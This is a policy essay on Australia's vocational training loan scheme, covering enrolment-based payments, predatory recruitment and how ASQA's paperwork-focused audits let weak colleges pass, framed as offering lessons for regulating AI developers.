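# Process audits and low-quality training in Australia, and the lessons for overseeing AI developers

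## How vocational training in Australia is provided, certified and regulated

Vocational education and training (VET) prepares people for particular jobs, such as plumbing, aged care or office management. In 2022 it had 4.5 million students, about a quarter of Australia's population aged 15 to 64, compared with about 1.55 million at university, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Overview of VET sector*.

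Between 2009 and 2016, private colleges in this system received billions of dollars in federal student loans. Many of them taught little, although all were officially registered and subject to audit. The episode is therefore useful to people outside education, including the officials now working out how to oversee the companies that train the most capable AI models. These officials must also decide whether an inspector should examine a company's procedures, its own plans for controlling risk, or the results it achieves.

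### One organisation teaches, tests and certifies

A training provider, officially called a registered training organisation (RTO), is registered to teach, assess and issue nationally recognised vocational qualifications. Australia had 3,589 training providers in 2022. Of these, 2,884 were private and only 24 were TAFE institutes, the government-owned colleges of technical and further education. The rest were mostly schools, community bodies and enterprises. Courses range from part-day classes for under $100 to specialised qualifications that take years and cost many thousands of dollars.

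Vocational qualifications range from Certificate I to Advanced Diploma, the lower six levels of the ten-level Australian Qualifications Framework. The upper levels are university degrees. A qualification has the same title and national standing whoever issues it.

The same provider teaches students, judges whether they have learned, and issues their certificates based on that judgement, much as if a driving school issued licences to its own pupils. Universities also mark their own students, but Australia has only 42 of them and employers tend to know them by name.

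### Competency-based training

Under competency-based training, students earn a qualification by showing they can do a set of defined tasks to a defined standard, however long that takes. The Australian Skills Quality Authority (ASQA), the national regulator of most training providers since July 2011, explains this system in *A review of issues relating to unduly short training* (2017).

Committees of people from each industry write that industry's "training package". The package consists mainly of units of competency, each describing something a worker must be able to do and the evidence an assessor needs to see before passing a student. A qualification is a set of these units. The provider decides on the lessons, the hours and the assessment tasks. When the provider's own assessor judges the student competent in every unit, the provider issues the qualification. Where no package covers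 an occupation, a provider or another body can write a course and submit it to a regulator for approval as an "accredited course".

This approach makes sense because people learn at different speeds, and a cook with ten years in restaurant kitchens should not have to sit through a year of classes to gain a certificate in cookery. Providers can give formal credit for skills a student already has. But this means that time spent in training no longer works as a check. The national framework sets a "volume of learning" for each level, but the ranges are wide: 1,200 to 2,400 hours for a diploma, and 600 to 2,400 for a Certificate IV. The hours include private study, and the framework does not specify how many of them a teacher must supervise. ASQA warned that a provider could defend a very short course by calling the remaining hours self-directed. Some industry committees published advice on duration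 in companion volumes to their packages, but ASQA had no power to audit providers against that advice. According to ASQA's web page for the review, ministers did not agree to allow minimum durations until September 2019, and then only in exceptional high-risk circumstances.

Most comparable countries have kept some outside check on the result. In Germany, an examination board of an employer, a union representative and a teacher tests the student at the end. New Zealand and England let providers assess their own students, but outsiders then moderate or verify the marking. In Australia, according to ASQA's comparison of national systems, the equivalent check is that the regulator may audit the provider. Misko (2015), in *Regulating and quality-assuring VET*, a review of overseas practice, lists burden and expense as the main drawbacks of external assessment, but also concludes that outside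 assessors who know the occupation can protect the integrity of a qualification.

Assessors are trained in the same system as the students they assess. The standard qualification for vocational teachers is the Certificate IV in Training and Assessment. When ASQA surveyed advertised course lengths in 2015, it found that this was the Certificate IV most often offered in less than half the minimum time. ASQA saw this as a risk to all vocational training, since badly prepared assessors go on to certify other people.

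### A market whose buyers see little

Until the 1990s, state-owned TAFE colleges delivered nearly all formally recognised training. Zoellner's *Submission on the Productivity Commission Interim Report* traces the end of this near-monopoly to the 1990 Deveson report, which argued for choice and competition, and to *Working Nation*, a 1994 federal white paper. In the same period, federal and state governments set up a national training authority to build "an open and competitive training market" of public and private providers. Both major parties supported the policy. Its version for apprentices was "User Choice", under which the employer picks a provider and public money follows the apprentice. Victoria moved early among the states, deciding in 2008 to open publicly funded training to private competition.

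Competition in a market like this gives sellers a reason to offer good training only if buyers can tell it from bad training. Tom Karmel, then head of the National Centre for Vocational Education Research (NCVER), called the role of information "critical" in his foreword to NCVER's *Competition in the training market*, a 2009 collection of essays published before lending to vocational students grew rapidly.

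Students find it hard to judge training in advance because they lack the knowledge they are paying to acquire. Someone who has never worked in aged care cannot easily tell whether a twelve-week course covers what the job demands, and finds out only at work, after paying. Few people take the same diploma twice, so a provider seldom loses repeat business by training students badly. Employers see the same certificate whether or not the provider was careful, and learn the difference some weeks after hiring. By then, poor training may have harmed a patient or workmate who had no part in choosing the course.

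Published information did little to help prospective students compare courses. ASQA's staff looked at 3,087 provider websites in 2015 and found course lengths given in hours, weeks, months and years. Some providers used "duration" to mean how long the student could log in to the online materials. Advertised lengths for the same qualification varied greatly between providers. Of 11,677 advertisements for full-time courses, more than a quarter gave a duration below the framework's minimum and almost 8 per cent gave less than half of it. ASQA did not call all of these courses poor, since a provider may have good reasons for a short course, such as students who already do the job. But prospective students could not tell which short courses were justified. The government's comparison website, My Skills, relied on the durations providers chose to report.

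Completion and satisfaction rates are also hard to interpret as measures of training quality. Among students who began a nationally recognised qualification in 2018, 47.6 per cent finished, but many people leave because they change jobs, and some only wanted a few units. In 2023, 88.1 per cent of those who completed a qualification said they were satisfied with the training, as did 76.6 per cent of those who dropped out. Because most dropouts are satisfied too, it is hard to use satisfaction scores to identify a provider that taught almost nothing.

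As early as 2005, Damon Anderson reported in NCVER's *Trading places* that competition appeared to have improved choice, flexibility and innovation, but to have generally worsened quality, efficiency and access for disadvantaged students. Toner (2014), in *Contracting out publicly funded vocational education*, attributed persistent concerns about quality to the nature of publicly funded training, and concluded that it generally fails the minimum conditions for contracting out efficiently. Zoellner disagrees in part. He points to short courses that the law requires for certain jobs, such as first aid and the responsible service of alcohol, where private firms deliver about two-thirds of enrolments and buyers mostly pay for the courses themselves. This is a fair objection to any claim that training markets must always fail, but his evidence covers enrolments and funding and does not show how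 many students learned the skills.

### Who regulated what

If buyers could not judge the quality of training, public bodies had to, and Australia divided that job among several of them. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits government bodies for Parliament, described this division in its December 2016 audit of VET FEE-HELP, the loan scheme that paid course fees directly to providers.

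| Body | Its job, 2011 to 2016 | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| The department (the federal education department) | Approved providers for student loans and paid them | Providers offering loans: five in 2008, 282 by mid-2016 |
| ASQA | Registered and audited providers, accredited courses | Most providers outside Victoria and Western Australia, and some within them |
| Victorian Registration and Qualifications Authority | Registered and audited providers | Providers teaching only domestic students, only in Victoria |
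| Training Accreditation Council | Registered and audited providers | Providers teaching only domestic students, only in Western Australia |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Acted against misleading or unconscionable conduct | Businesses in every industry, alongside state consumer agencies |

ASQA took over from most of the state regulators during 2011 and 2012. Victoria and Western Australia still have their own, according to DEWR's *Vocational education and training (VET) regulators*. Even there, a provider came under ASQA if it enrolled overseas students or taught anyone in another state, including online. The regulators enforced national standards agreed by federal and state ministers, and training packages written by the industry committees.

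A provider that wanted loan money therefore needed permission from two bodies. Registration with ASQA or a state regulator let it teach and issue qualifications. Approval from the department, which required registration among other conditions, let its students borrow. At the end of June 2016 there were 4,632 registered providers, about 6 per cent of which had access to loans. The ACCC granted neither permission. It could pursue a college that lied to students while recruiting them, but the training regulators were responsible for overseeing the quality of teaching.

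### Three kinds of rule

Auditors look for different things depending on the kind of rule they are enforcing. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes.

A process standard is a rule about how a firm must do or document its work, and it applies while the work is being done. Accredited courses in Australia come close to having one, because the course document must state nominal hours (the hours of supervised teaching and assessment each unit needs) and the provider must supply the amount of training the course requires. Some occupational licensing bodies went further and set compulsory course lengths because they did not trust the certificates. An auditor can use a timetable and an attendance roll to check whether a provider followed such a rule,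 but those records don't show whether students learned anything.

An outcome standard is a rule that requires a particular result. Coglianese and Lazer call this performance-based regulation. The German final examination works this way, since apprentices qualify only by demonstrating their skills to examiners from outside the college, whatever happened in class.

A management-based rule requires a firm to write and follow its own plan for controlling risks. Australian providers must develop a training and assessment strategy for each qualification, covering how they will teach it, over what period and how they will test it. ASQA then reviews the training and assessment that the provider plans and delivers. Some scholars have called rules of this type "process-based", which invites confusion with process standards, where the regulator rather than the firm chooses the steps.

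The Australian system is harder to classify than these definitions suggest. A unit of competency is formally an outcome standard, since it states what the graduate must be able to do. But the provider decides whether the graduate can do it, so regulators mostly saw the provider's plan and its own records of having met the standard.

Management-based rules need not be a mistake. Coglianese and Lazer argue that they suit industries where firms differ widely and regulators find the results hard to observe, and both are true of training. They also warn that such rules leave it unclear what counts as good management. Their evidence comes from food safety, chemical plants and pollution. An American meat plant must identify the points in its process where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor those limits and keep records. Government inspectors read the records but can also test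 samples of the meat, and a plant that ships contaminated food has broken the rules even if its plan looked good. Australian training had no routine equivalent of this testing, because nobody from outside the provider regularly tested the graduates.

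## How student loans paid providers for enrolments instead of training

Under VET FEE-HELP, a provider earned its fee once a student had enrolled and not withdrawn by a set date, whether or not the student graduated.

The scheme started in 2008 and copied the loans that Australian university students already had. Students paid nothing up front but owed the government the course fee, and the tax office collected repayments once their income passed a threshold, which was $54,869 in 2016–17. If a student never earned that much, the provider kept its fee and the taxpayer bore the loss, whereas a bank would have lost its own money.

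### From the student's signature to the provider's account

The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the VET FEE-HELP Scheme* (2016) traces the loan process from the loan form to the monthly payment. A student could get the form only from the provider or from an agent or broker working for it. By signing, students declared that they had read a government booklet about the loan, but the department played no part in the application and had no way of checking whether they had read it.

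Each loan application had to include a tax file number, the personal identifier the tax office issues. If the student had not supplied one, the provider could ask the tax office for it. From 2009 the tax office answered thousands of these requests, some listing as many as 200 students. Some people later swore they had given no number, or had made one up for a broker because they suspected a scam, yet the department's records showed them with an enrolment and a debt. The tax office ended the practice in September 2016.

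The debt arose on the "census date", the last day a student could withdraw without incurring it. *Second Reading*, Keith Pitt's 2015 speech to Parliament on changes to the scheme, described some providers charging withdrawal fees of several thousand dollars, which the government banned that July. Students who wanted to leave could therefore face a large immediate bill that they would avoid by staying. After the census date, only special circumstances such as illness could cancel the debt, and until 2016 the student had to apply first to the provider that had received the money. From that year, providers also had to spread the fee over at least three periods of the course, so that the debt grew as the student progressed.

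The department paid providers in advance. Each October a provider estimated how many students it would enrol in the next calendar year, how many would borrow, and what the average course would cost. The department assessed the estimate and paid the approved amount in 12 monthly instalments. The provider could request a change up to four times during the year. From May 2013 a provider expecting over 10 per cent more than the year before had to justify the increase, and the justifications included a new campus, extra course modules and "a new strategic marketing initiative".

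Afterwards the department compared its payments with the enrolments providers had reported. The two figures agreed closely, with the advance payments exceeding the recorded loans by 0.11 per cent in 2012 and 2.2 per cent in 2014. Both figures came from the providers, which until April 2016 confirmed their own data by ticking a box, so the close match did not show that the enrolments were genuine. When the department surveyed students of providers it already suspected, about a quarter of the enrolments belonged to people who did not know they had enrolled or borrowed. Nobody knows how common this was at other providers. The department had always had the power to pay risky providers in arrears, but in 2016, when the problems were well known, it had used that power on only one provider by mid-September.

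The department did not check at any point in this sequence that a student was attending, or was capable of doing the course. In 2016 it was still in court over whether the law obliged it to pay on a record of enrolment alone. Michael Lavarch, a commissioner at ASQA, told an Australian Senate inquiry that year that keeping students on after enrolment "just became a cost". The department told Parliament that the completion rate was 26.1 per cent in 2013 and 22 per cent in 2014.

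### Who could join after 2012

Under the scheme's original, stricter rule, students could borrow for a diploma only if it counted as credit towards a higher education qualification, so the provider needed an arrangement with a university or similar institution. This gave that institution a reason to check the course, since it would have to teach any student it admitted with a worthless diploma.

The credit rule also kept most providers out of the loan scheme. In a single year, 562 providers began an application for loan approval but never submitted it, and a review the government released in June 2012 found that the scheme had grown more slowly than expected. Many more providers had joined in Victoria, which had been exempt from the rule since 2009 as a reward for opening its training market to competition. Parliament abolished the rule nationwide in November 2012, although an official impact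 statement that year had recommended phasing in the redesign over three years. Students with state subsidies could now borrow outside Victoria too, and from 2013 a trial extended loans to some Certificate IV courses.

From then on, any registered provider could offer loans if it passed the department's checks. The department used 26 indicators of financial risk, examined the honesty and record of the people in charge, and required a scheme to protect students if the provider collapsed. Of 1,538 applications that providers began between January 2009 and August 2016, they withdrew or discarded 925. But to judge the quality of training, the department relied mostly on the provider's registration and a standard question to ASQA about whether it had concerns. An approved provider did not have to reapply while its registration lasted. By mid-2016 about 85 per cent of approved providers were private.

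Lending had been $25.6 million in 2009. The department gave the 2016 Senate inquiry these figures for the years of rapid growth, from which the average loan follows by division:

| Year | Students with loans | Total loans | Average loan per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 55,115 | $325 million | $5,900 |
| 2013 | 100,035 | $699 million | $7,000 |
| 2014 | 202,776 | $1,757 million | $8,700 |
| 2015 | 272,026 | $2,915 million | $10,700 |

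Student numbers rose about fivefold in three years, but lending rose ninefold because prices also rose. The average course fee went from $4,060 in 2009 to $13,911 in 2015. The cost far exceeded the department's forecasts, even though enrolments fell short of them.

Prices could rise like this because students paid nothing at the time and might never pay. In April 2016 one provider charged $5,492 for a Diploma of Graphic Design and another charged $59,860 for the same qualification. Prices were hard to compare on the government's My Skills website, which listed none for 91 per cent of loan-funded courses that month. The Mitchell Institute, an education policy centre at Victoria University, reported in its submission, *Response to Commonwealth Government’s discussion paper*, that enrolments in full-fee courses with loans rose while cheaper, state-funded enrolments in the same courses fell.

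Payments to some providers rose very quickly. The department paid the Phoenix Institute of Australia $2.5 million in 2014 and $106.7 million in 2015. Its payments to Careers Australia rose from $14.1 million in 2012 to $74.0 million in 2013. The government actuary calculated that 14 providers ASQA had identified as problematic received almost 55 per cent of the loans in 2014, though they made up less than 6 per cent of approved providers.

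### Brokers, laptops and doorsteps

Each new enrolment was worth thousands of dollars to a provider, so recruiting students was profitable. Many providers used brokers and agents, whom the scheme's rules did not cover at first. Some recruiters phoned strangers or knocked on doors in poor neighbourhoods, offering free laptops, tablets, cash or vouchers to people who signed up. They described the courses as "free" or "government funded". The government banned the gifts in April 2015 and the misleading descriptions that July.

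Recruiters targeted Indigenous Australians, older people and people with disabilities, and signed some of them up for courses they could never complete. Jeannie Rea, president of the university staff union, told the Senate inquiry that the union began hearing such stories soon after the expansion. In one, a mother signed up on her doorstep for a course she could not do because of her disability. Scott Gregson, who ran consumer enforcement at the ACCC, said recruiters had singled out Indigenous and rural communities, and called their tactics "appalling".

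These choices made commercial sense. People with little schooling were less likely to understand the form, and those on very low incomes would probably never earn enough to have to repay the loan, so the promise of a free course sounded true. But they still owed the debt, which the government indexed every year. It also counted towards the maximum a person could borrow over a lifetime for vocational or full-fee university study ($99,389 for most students in 2016), so someone with a useless diploma could borrow less for a good one.

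Complaints to the department followed the same pattern. It recorded 839 in 2015, of which 311 disputed a debt, 233 concerned marketing and only 77 were about quality. People who do not know they are enrolled are unlikely to complain about the teaching. The counts are rough, since auditors found that 93 complaints concerned other loan schemes or belonged in no loan category, and another 75 were duplicates or follow-ups.

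In August 2016 the government actuary estimated that about $2.2 billion of the loans would never be repaid. Providers had issued $1.2 billion of this inappropriately in 2014 and 2015, about a quarter of all lending in those years. The other $1.0 billion was mostly lending to people whom the actuary did not expect to earn enough to repay debts from 2015–16. Any scheme that ties repayments to income has some losses of this second kind, even when the teaching is good, so not all of the $2.2 billion was due to misconduct. But the estimate also leaves out people who have repaid, or will repay, loans for courses that taught them little.

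### Why the thorough college loses

Suppose two private colleges offer the same diploma for $12,000, and every student borrows the whole fee. The figures in this example are invented.

| Per student | Thorough college | Minimal college |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the department | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Teaching and assessment | $8,500 | $1,500 |
| Recruitment | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Surplus | $2,500 | $5,500 |

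A college that provides minimal training puts some reading online, hires one teacher for several hundred students, and spends part of the savings on a broker's commission and a laptop for each recruit. A prospective student approached at home sees a diploma with the same title and price as one from a college that provides full training, but with a laptop included.

The thorough college could survive on $2,500 a student if students kept coming. But it has only $3,500 left from each fee after paying its teachers, so it would lose $1,500 a student if it paid the broker $5,000. The minimal college has $10,500 left and can always outbid it. The thorough college can accept that it will shrink, cut its teaching, or raise its fee. A fee of $13,500 would let it match the broker's price and break even, and students may hardly notice because they pay nothing now, but the minimal college can raise its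 fee as well.

Paying only for students who finished would still have rewarded colleges for passing students who hadn't learned enough, because colleges mark their own students. If the minimal college honestly passed one student in ten, it would lose $5,300 per enrolment. By passing everyone, it would return to a surplus of $5,500, while a thorough college that teaches everyone and passes eight in ten would make $100. This problem already existed in other government-funded training, where, as Toner points out, a substantial part of a provider's income depended on completions. Providers there could earn more by shortening courses and lowering the standard for a pass.

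George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", which Toner cites, explains how bad products can drive out good ones. Buyers of used cars cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so they offer a price in between, and owners of sound cars refuse to sell at it. With student loans, the price did not have to fall. A poor course could sell for as much as a good one, and the provider could use what it saved on teaching to recruit more students. A 2016 post on a social policy blog, Power to Persuade's *Social Service Futures*, warns that competition in this sector is likely to attract "markets in 'bads' that repeatedly dislodge markets in 'goods'".

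Toner, writing about government-funded training in general, argues that a contract cannot specify exactly what good training consists of, so a provider can cut quality without clearly breaching it. Many courses also need little equipment and few specialised staff, so their providers have little to lose if a regulator closes them, and penalties deter them less. Owners of private colleges can keep the money saved by shortening a course, but staff at public colleges cannot.

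He also found cases in which nobody had a reason to complain. New South Wales's anti-corruption commission investigated training for security guards, builders and operators of heavy machinery. Students wanted the licence, employers wanted staff quickly, and private trainers could earn more by passing people sooner. The commission concluded that the fraud was large enough to threaten the survival of legitimate providers in those fields. This is the clearest evidence that bad training drives out good training, but it comes from courses that students needed for a licence. Many VET FEE-HELP students, by contrast, had no use for the certificate, and some complained once they learned of the debt.

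### A few dishonest providers or a bad design

Many people in the industry and in government concluded more narrowly that most providers were honest and a few had caused the damage. When the Parliament of Australia examined a reform bill in 2015, some submissions blamed the unethical practices of certain for-profit providers rather than the loan scheme itself. The 2016 Senate report also attributed the unscrupulous behaviour to "a small number of providers", and the ACCC had particular concerns about roughly 20 colleges.

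Each side of politics stressed one of the two explanations. In *Release of the Redesigning VET FEE-HELP Discussion Paper*, Scott Ryan, then the responsible minister, blamed the previous Labor government's expansion of the scheme and said it had led providers to pursue profit over student outcomes. Labor's leader, Bill Shorten, promised to clean out "dodgy private providers". He said the ten largest private recipients had taken $900 million in 2014 while fewer than 5 per cent of their students graduated, a cost of $215,259 per graduate. If he counted only that year's graduates, the figure overstates the eventual cost per graduate, because many students in a fast-growing college have only just started.

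The finding that 14 providers had almost 55 per cent of the loans supports the narrower view, at least as a description of where the money went, but it is weaker evidence that the design was not at fault. The colleges in the worked example would produce the same concentration even if most of them remained thorough, because the minimal college recruits faster and soon has most of the students. The actuary also counted only providers that had already attracted ASQA's attention, so the figure doesn't show how well the others taught.

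There is no good evidence for the stronger claim that the loans dragged down the whole industry. Supporting it would require showing that honest providers cut their teaching or closed because they could not compete for students, and nobody appears to have measured this. The fall in cheaper, state-funded enrolments offers some support, but it could also reflect cuts in state funding. Many providers had other income from employers, overseas students or state contracts, and some presumably cared about their reputation.

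In *Australian Government failure and the VET FEE-HELP loan programme*, Fellows and Dollery (2020) trace the exploitation to the features that were meant to widen access. This explanation fits the sequence of events better than dishonesty alone. Dishonest operators existed before 2012, as the licensing frauds show, but they could not collect $100 million a year in federal loans.

Governments may still have good reason to pay private colleges. Toner opposed a return to a public monopoly because private providers had brought more flexible times and places of study and some new teaching methods. Michael Keating, a former head of the public service, argued in Pearls and Irritations, an online policy journal, that a market with public funding and poorly informed buyers has to be regulated. He thought Victoria could have avoided its budget overruns, and its surplus of places in some courses, if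 business and government had kept more control over the number of places. VET FEE-HELP did not limit the number of loans and, until 2016, had no general ceiling on what one provider could receive, so a college that recruited ten times as many students could expect about ten times the money.

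## What the audits checked and how poor providers passed them

A provider that lost its registration also lost the right to offer loans, so ASQA could in principle have cut off loan money to any college that taught very little. It completed 1,364 audits in 2012–13 and 1,515 the year after, and its auditors found faults at most of the providers they visited. But most of those providers then sent in corrected evidence, and ASQA found them compliant.

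### What set off an audit

ASQA's *Annual Report 2013–14* attributes about 90 per cent of the regulator's audits up to June 2014 to applications to register, renew a registration or add courses. ASQA audited every new applicant and typically went back about 12 months later. It scored applications to renew or add courses for risk, and was more likely to audit the risky ones. A college that made no applications could go years without a visit. By June 2014, three years after it began work, ASQA had audited about 49 per cent of its providers.

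In the other 10 per cent of audits, ASQA chose providers it already suspected. After roughly 2,900 audits that began with an application, it refused to renew 113 registrations, or about 4 for every 100 audits. After roughly 320 targeted audits, it cancelled or suspended 130 registrations, or about 40 for every 100. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since ASQA already suspected the second group, and many of the first group were new applicants with no registration to lose. But ASQA concluded that routine renewal audits were its least effective way of finding poor providers. In 2015 Senator Birmingham, then the minister responsible for training, cited that advice in support of a bill that lengthened registration from five years to seven.

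By then ASQA was starting more audits on its own initiative. These "compliance audits", which include the follow-up visits to new providers, rose from 17 per cent of all audits in 2012–13 to 38 per cent in 2014–15, according to ASQA's *Annual Report 2014–15*.

Complaints could also prompt an audit, but many went no further than an exchange of letters. According to the Australian Senate's *Complaints to ASQA* (2015), a written reply from ASQA to a senator, staff first checked that the student had complained to the provider, then usually told the provider about the complaint and gave it a deadline to respond. ASQA received 1,508 complaints in 2014. Of the 1,263 it had closed by the time of its reply, it upheld 25 per cent and closed another 42 per cent because the complainant could not supply enough information.

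ASQA had the power to arrive unannounced, but a speaker in a discussion it published (ASQA, 2020) said it usually sent a notice naming the lead auditor and a date already negotiated with the provider. That account is from after the loan years, and ASQA may have handled notice differently before. Agreeing on a date in advance gives providers time to gather their staff and files, but it also gives dishonest providers time to fabricate files.

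### What the auditors examined

ASQA's *Audit report* (put online in 2022) gives an example of the procedure. It records a May 2015 visit to Deaf Services Queensland, a century-old charity that wanted to register to teach interpreting and Auslan, the Australian sign language. The auditors found the charity compliant, and the report contains no sign of wrongdoing.

Two auditors made one site visit to the charity and interviewed six people, including the chief executive, a trainer and a consultant. The charity withdrew one of its four proposed qualifications during the visit, and the auditors sampled the other three. They worked through the national standards clause by clause, marking yes or no against a list of points.

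| What the auditors examined | What they had to decide |
|---|---|
| Training and assessment strategies | Whether the charity had one for each qualification, whether it matched the official requirements and set a suitable amount of training |
| Assessment tools for four units | Whether the tasks covered every part of the unit and came with criteria for a pass |
| Plan for checking its own marking | Whether it covered every qualification at least once in five years, and half of them within three |
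| Trainers' records | Whether each trainer had the teaching certificate, the job skills and recent industry experience |
| Resources | Whether the charity had enough staff, facilities and learning materials |

The auditors carefully reviewed the charity's plan, but the charity had no students in these courses yet. They therefore could not look at any completed assessments, and they marked the clause about independent checks on marking as "not audited". Every new college went through the same kind of audit before it taught anyone. ASQA approved 286 such applicants in 2013–14 and rejected 44.

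Auditors could also ask for student files if a provider was already teaching. A file might hold a student's completed tasks and the assessor's decision, and auditors considered whether the provider had checked that the work was the student's own. But the provider had produced every page in the file. An auditor could see that an assessor had recorded a student as competent and that the tasks covered the unit, but it was much harder to tell from the file alone whether the student could do the job.

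In July 2015, ASQA commissioner Michael Lavarch described the problem to the Senate inquiry by contrasting regulating how a cake is made with tasting it. ASQA regulated how the cake was made. Tasting it would have meant having someone from outside the provider test a sample of its graduates on the skills they were certified to have.

ASQA worked to make its audits consistent. Auditors met to compare decisions, reviewed each other's reports, and kept a log of agreed positions on disputed points. They also had model wording for describing faults and the corrections needed. This made the process fairer to providers, since the result depended less on which auditor they got. But agreement between auditors about a provider's documents didn't show whether its graduates had been trained well.

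ASQA's *Satisfaction with regulator’s audit processes remains high* (2014) reported the results of its ninth survey of recently audited providers, who had few complaints. Their satisfaction is odd if most of them had just failed. It may mean that the auditors were fair and helpful, or that failing had few consequences for a provider.

### Twenty working days to put things right

When auditors found a fault, they wrote down the reasons, and the provider had up to 20 working days to send evidence that it had fixed the problem. ASQA then made a second finding on that evidence. Its report form had separate columns for the original finding and the finding "following rectification". If the provider still fell short, ASQA considered the provider's history and the risks before choosing a sanction, ranging from an extra condition on the provider's registration to cancellation.

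ASQA gave Parliament detailed results for two groups of audits. The first row below comes from the Australian Senate's *ASQA* (2015), and the second from a later answer, also titled *ASQA* (2015).

| Audits | Compliant at first | Compliant after rectification | Still not compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 538 audits, July 2014 to February 2015, under the 2012 standards | 142 (26%) | 312 (58%) | 84 (16%) |
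| First 154 audits of existing providers under the 2015 standards | 51 (33%) | 83 (54%) | 20 (13%) |

ASQA saw the first results as a "strong indicator" that most providers were willing to fix problems quickly, and noted that the faults were "sometimes technical in nature". This is partly right, since a missing trainer's certificate or a vague marking guide is a real fault, and a provider that corrects it has done what the auditor wanted. Government had also asked small organisations to follow complicated rules, and ASQA thought many of them struggled to understand what it expected.

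In 2013–14 almost 75 per cent of existing providers could not at first show that they met the standard for training and assessment, which ASQA called their "core business". After rectification, 21 per cent still could not. Results for the part of the standard that covered assessment were almost the same.

So many providers failed that the first finding did little to separate bad ones from careless ones. A college that taught well but kept untidy records would fail, as would one that taught almost nothing. If both sent in good documents within 20 working days, ASQA could find both compliant.

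The audit results, broken down by type of provider, gave no sign that private colleges were the source of the loan problem. At the first visit, 27 per cent of private providers were fully compliant, against 24 per cent of all other providers. After rectification, the figures were 85 and 83 per cent. These differences are too small to mean much, since ASQA counted only 63 providers in the second group. The comparison is also limited because most private providers offered no loans.

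The limit of twenty working days gave a provider enough time to rewrite a strategy, replace a test or hire someone, but not to reteach a diploma class, because a diploma is supposed to involve at least 1,200 hours of learning. Students who had already graduated generally kept their certificates, though in 2015 hundreds of graduates of Vocation, a private training company, had to hand theirs back, according to press reports cited in an Australian parliamentary inquiry.

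In some cases, ASQA still offers providers 20 days to fix faults when it first reports them (ASQA, 2026).

### The chance of a lasting adverse finding

ASQA told the Senate inquiry that it had completed 4,387 audits between starting work and the end of 2014, covering 57 per cent of its providers. About 74 per cent of those audited had at least one fault at first, and 16 per cent were still non-compliant after rectification. The 16 per cent is a share of everyone audited, as the 84 out of 538 in the table shows, not just of those that failed at first.

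For a provider picked at random, the chance of being audited and still failing at the end was therefore:

0.57 × 0.16 ≈ 0.09

That is about one in eleven over three and a half years, or less than 3 per cent a year. In the worked example, the minimal college earned $3,000 more per student than the thorough one. With 1,000 students, it would gain an extra $3 million a year and face a small annual chance of a finding, which might lead only to a new condition on its registration.

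This estimate is rough, and it leaves out repeat audits, which would raise it. Audits reached 57 per cent of about 3,900 providers, or roughly 2,200, so the total comes to nearly two audits for each provider reached. If each of these had two audits, with an independent 16 per cent chance of failing each time, the chance that a provider was audited and failed at least once would be about 17 per cent. But the total includes visits to applicants that never registered, and a provider that has passed once probably finds it easier to pass again. The true figure for an average provider is likely between 9 and 17 per cent.

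A very poor provider faced worse odds than the average one, because ASQA aimed some of its audits at providers it suspected. Audits probably also had effects that this calculation leaves out. The prospect of an audit may have led some operators to teach better and deterred others from applying for registration. The number of registered providers in Australia fell by almost 400 between 2011 and 2015, which ASQA attributed partly to its own decisions and partly to competition.

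Failing an audit did not usually mean being closed down. In 2013–14 ASQA cancelled 25 registrations and suspended 49, about 2 per cent of its providers. The next year it cancelled 27 and suspended 54. It also sent 188 warnings in 2013–14 that it intended to cancel or suspend a registration, but that number was unusually high because some providers had not paid their fees.

The calculation also can't show how many of the 84 per cent of providers that passed taught their students properly, because nobody tested their graduates.

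### Passing without teaching better

Audit gaming means changing what an auditor sees without changing what the audit is meant to protect. A college could do this without forging anything. Suppose auditors found that its strategy for a diploma did not explain how one teacher could support 300 students. The college could hire more teachers, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or it could rewrite the strategy to include a timetable of online tutorials, a policy for students who fall behind and new marking guides. Rewriting it might take a competent person a week or two. The audit would have done some good if the college then ran the tutorials, but if it didn't, ASQA would probably not find out until the next audit, which might be years away.

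Providers could also buy ready-made training strategies and assessment tools from consultants and publishers, then adapt them and put their own names on them. A bought test may well be better than one written by an overworked teacher. But an auditor who reviews it is mostly judging the publisher's work, and learns little about how the provider uses it.

Consultants offer to handle the audit as well. eskills' *Audit response*, an undated sales page, advertises help with preparing for an audit, organising rectification evidence and writing the response to ASQA. LegalVision, a law firm, advises providers to check a random sample of their own student files and to hire an outside consultant for a "mini-audit" beforehand. This is sensible advice, and a consultant who finds a real gap in the teaching may persuade the owner to close it. But the provider is paying for a compliant finding, and often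 the cheapest way to get one is to improve the evidence rather than the teaching. Large colleges can also afford this help more easily, because a consultant's fee does not grow with every extra student.

A provider could go further and invent the evidence, for example by having staff complete students' tests. Auditors reading a file would have trouble spotting this unless the staff were careless.

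Nobody has counted how many providers passed their audits in these ways. The best evidence comes from a project that ASQA started in 2015 after noticing a rise in complaints about student loans. ASQA chose 16 loan providers because of complaints and added a control group of five large ones with no recent complaints, according to its *Update on targeted audits of VET FEE-HELP providers*. Its staff audited all 21 and interviewed 417 students, about 20 per provider.

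ASQA had results for 16 of the 21 audits when it published *Targeted audits of VET FEE-HELP providers* (2015) in October 2015. Seven of these providers had shown full compliance by the end of the process. ASQA (2016) reported the following May that it had cancelled the registration of four providers and imposed conditions on ten more.

Seven of the 21 providers passed a close inspection in a sector full of complaints. Some may have been good colleges, especially as the 21 included five that students had not recently complained about, and others may have been good at audits. The figures do not show which. ASQA took action against the other 14, or two-thirds, whereas 16 per cent of ordinary audits ended in an adverse finding. Most of that difference must come from choosing likely offenders. Interviewing students probably helped too, because a college can rewrite a strategy in 20 days but cannot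 easily change what its students remember. Audits could therefore find bad providers when ASQA chose likely offenders and interviewed their students.

### Courses too short to teach the skill

A course that is far too short is one of the few signs of poor training that outsiders can see. In its review of advertised course lengths, ASQA found many below the recommended minimum just by reading providers' websites. But it could not treat a short course as a breach, because the rules set no firm minimum length.

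Suppose a hypothetical college offers a diploma in 24 weeks, with ten hours of classes a week. That is 240 hours, while the actual minimum is 1,200. The college can make up the other 960 by stating in its strategy that students will study alone for 40 hours a week. An auditor may find this hard to believe, but nothing in the framework rules it out.

The recommended range applies to the whole qualification, not to single units, and the training packages generally don't set hours for units either. So if a college covers a unit on giving medicines in one afternoon, the auditor has no set length to compare that with.

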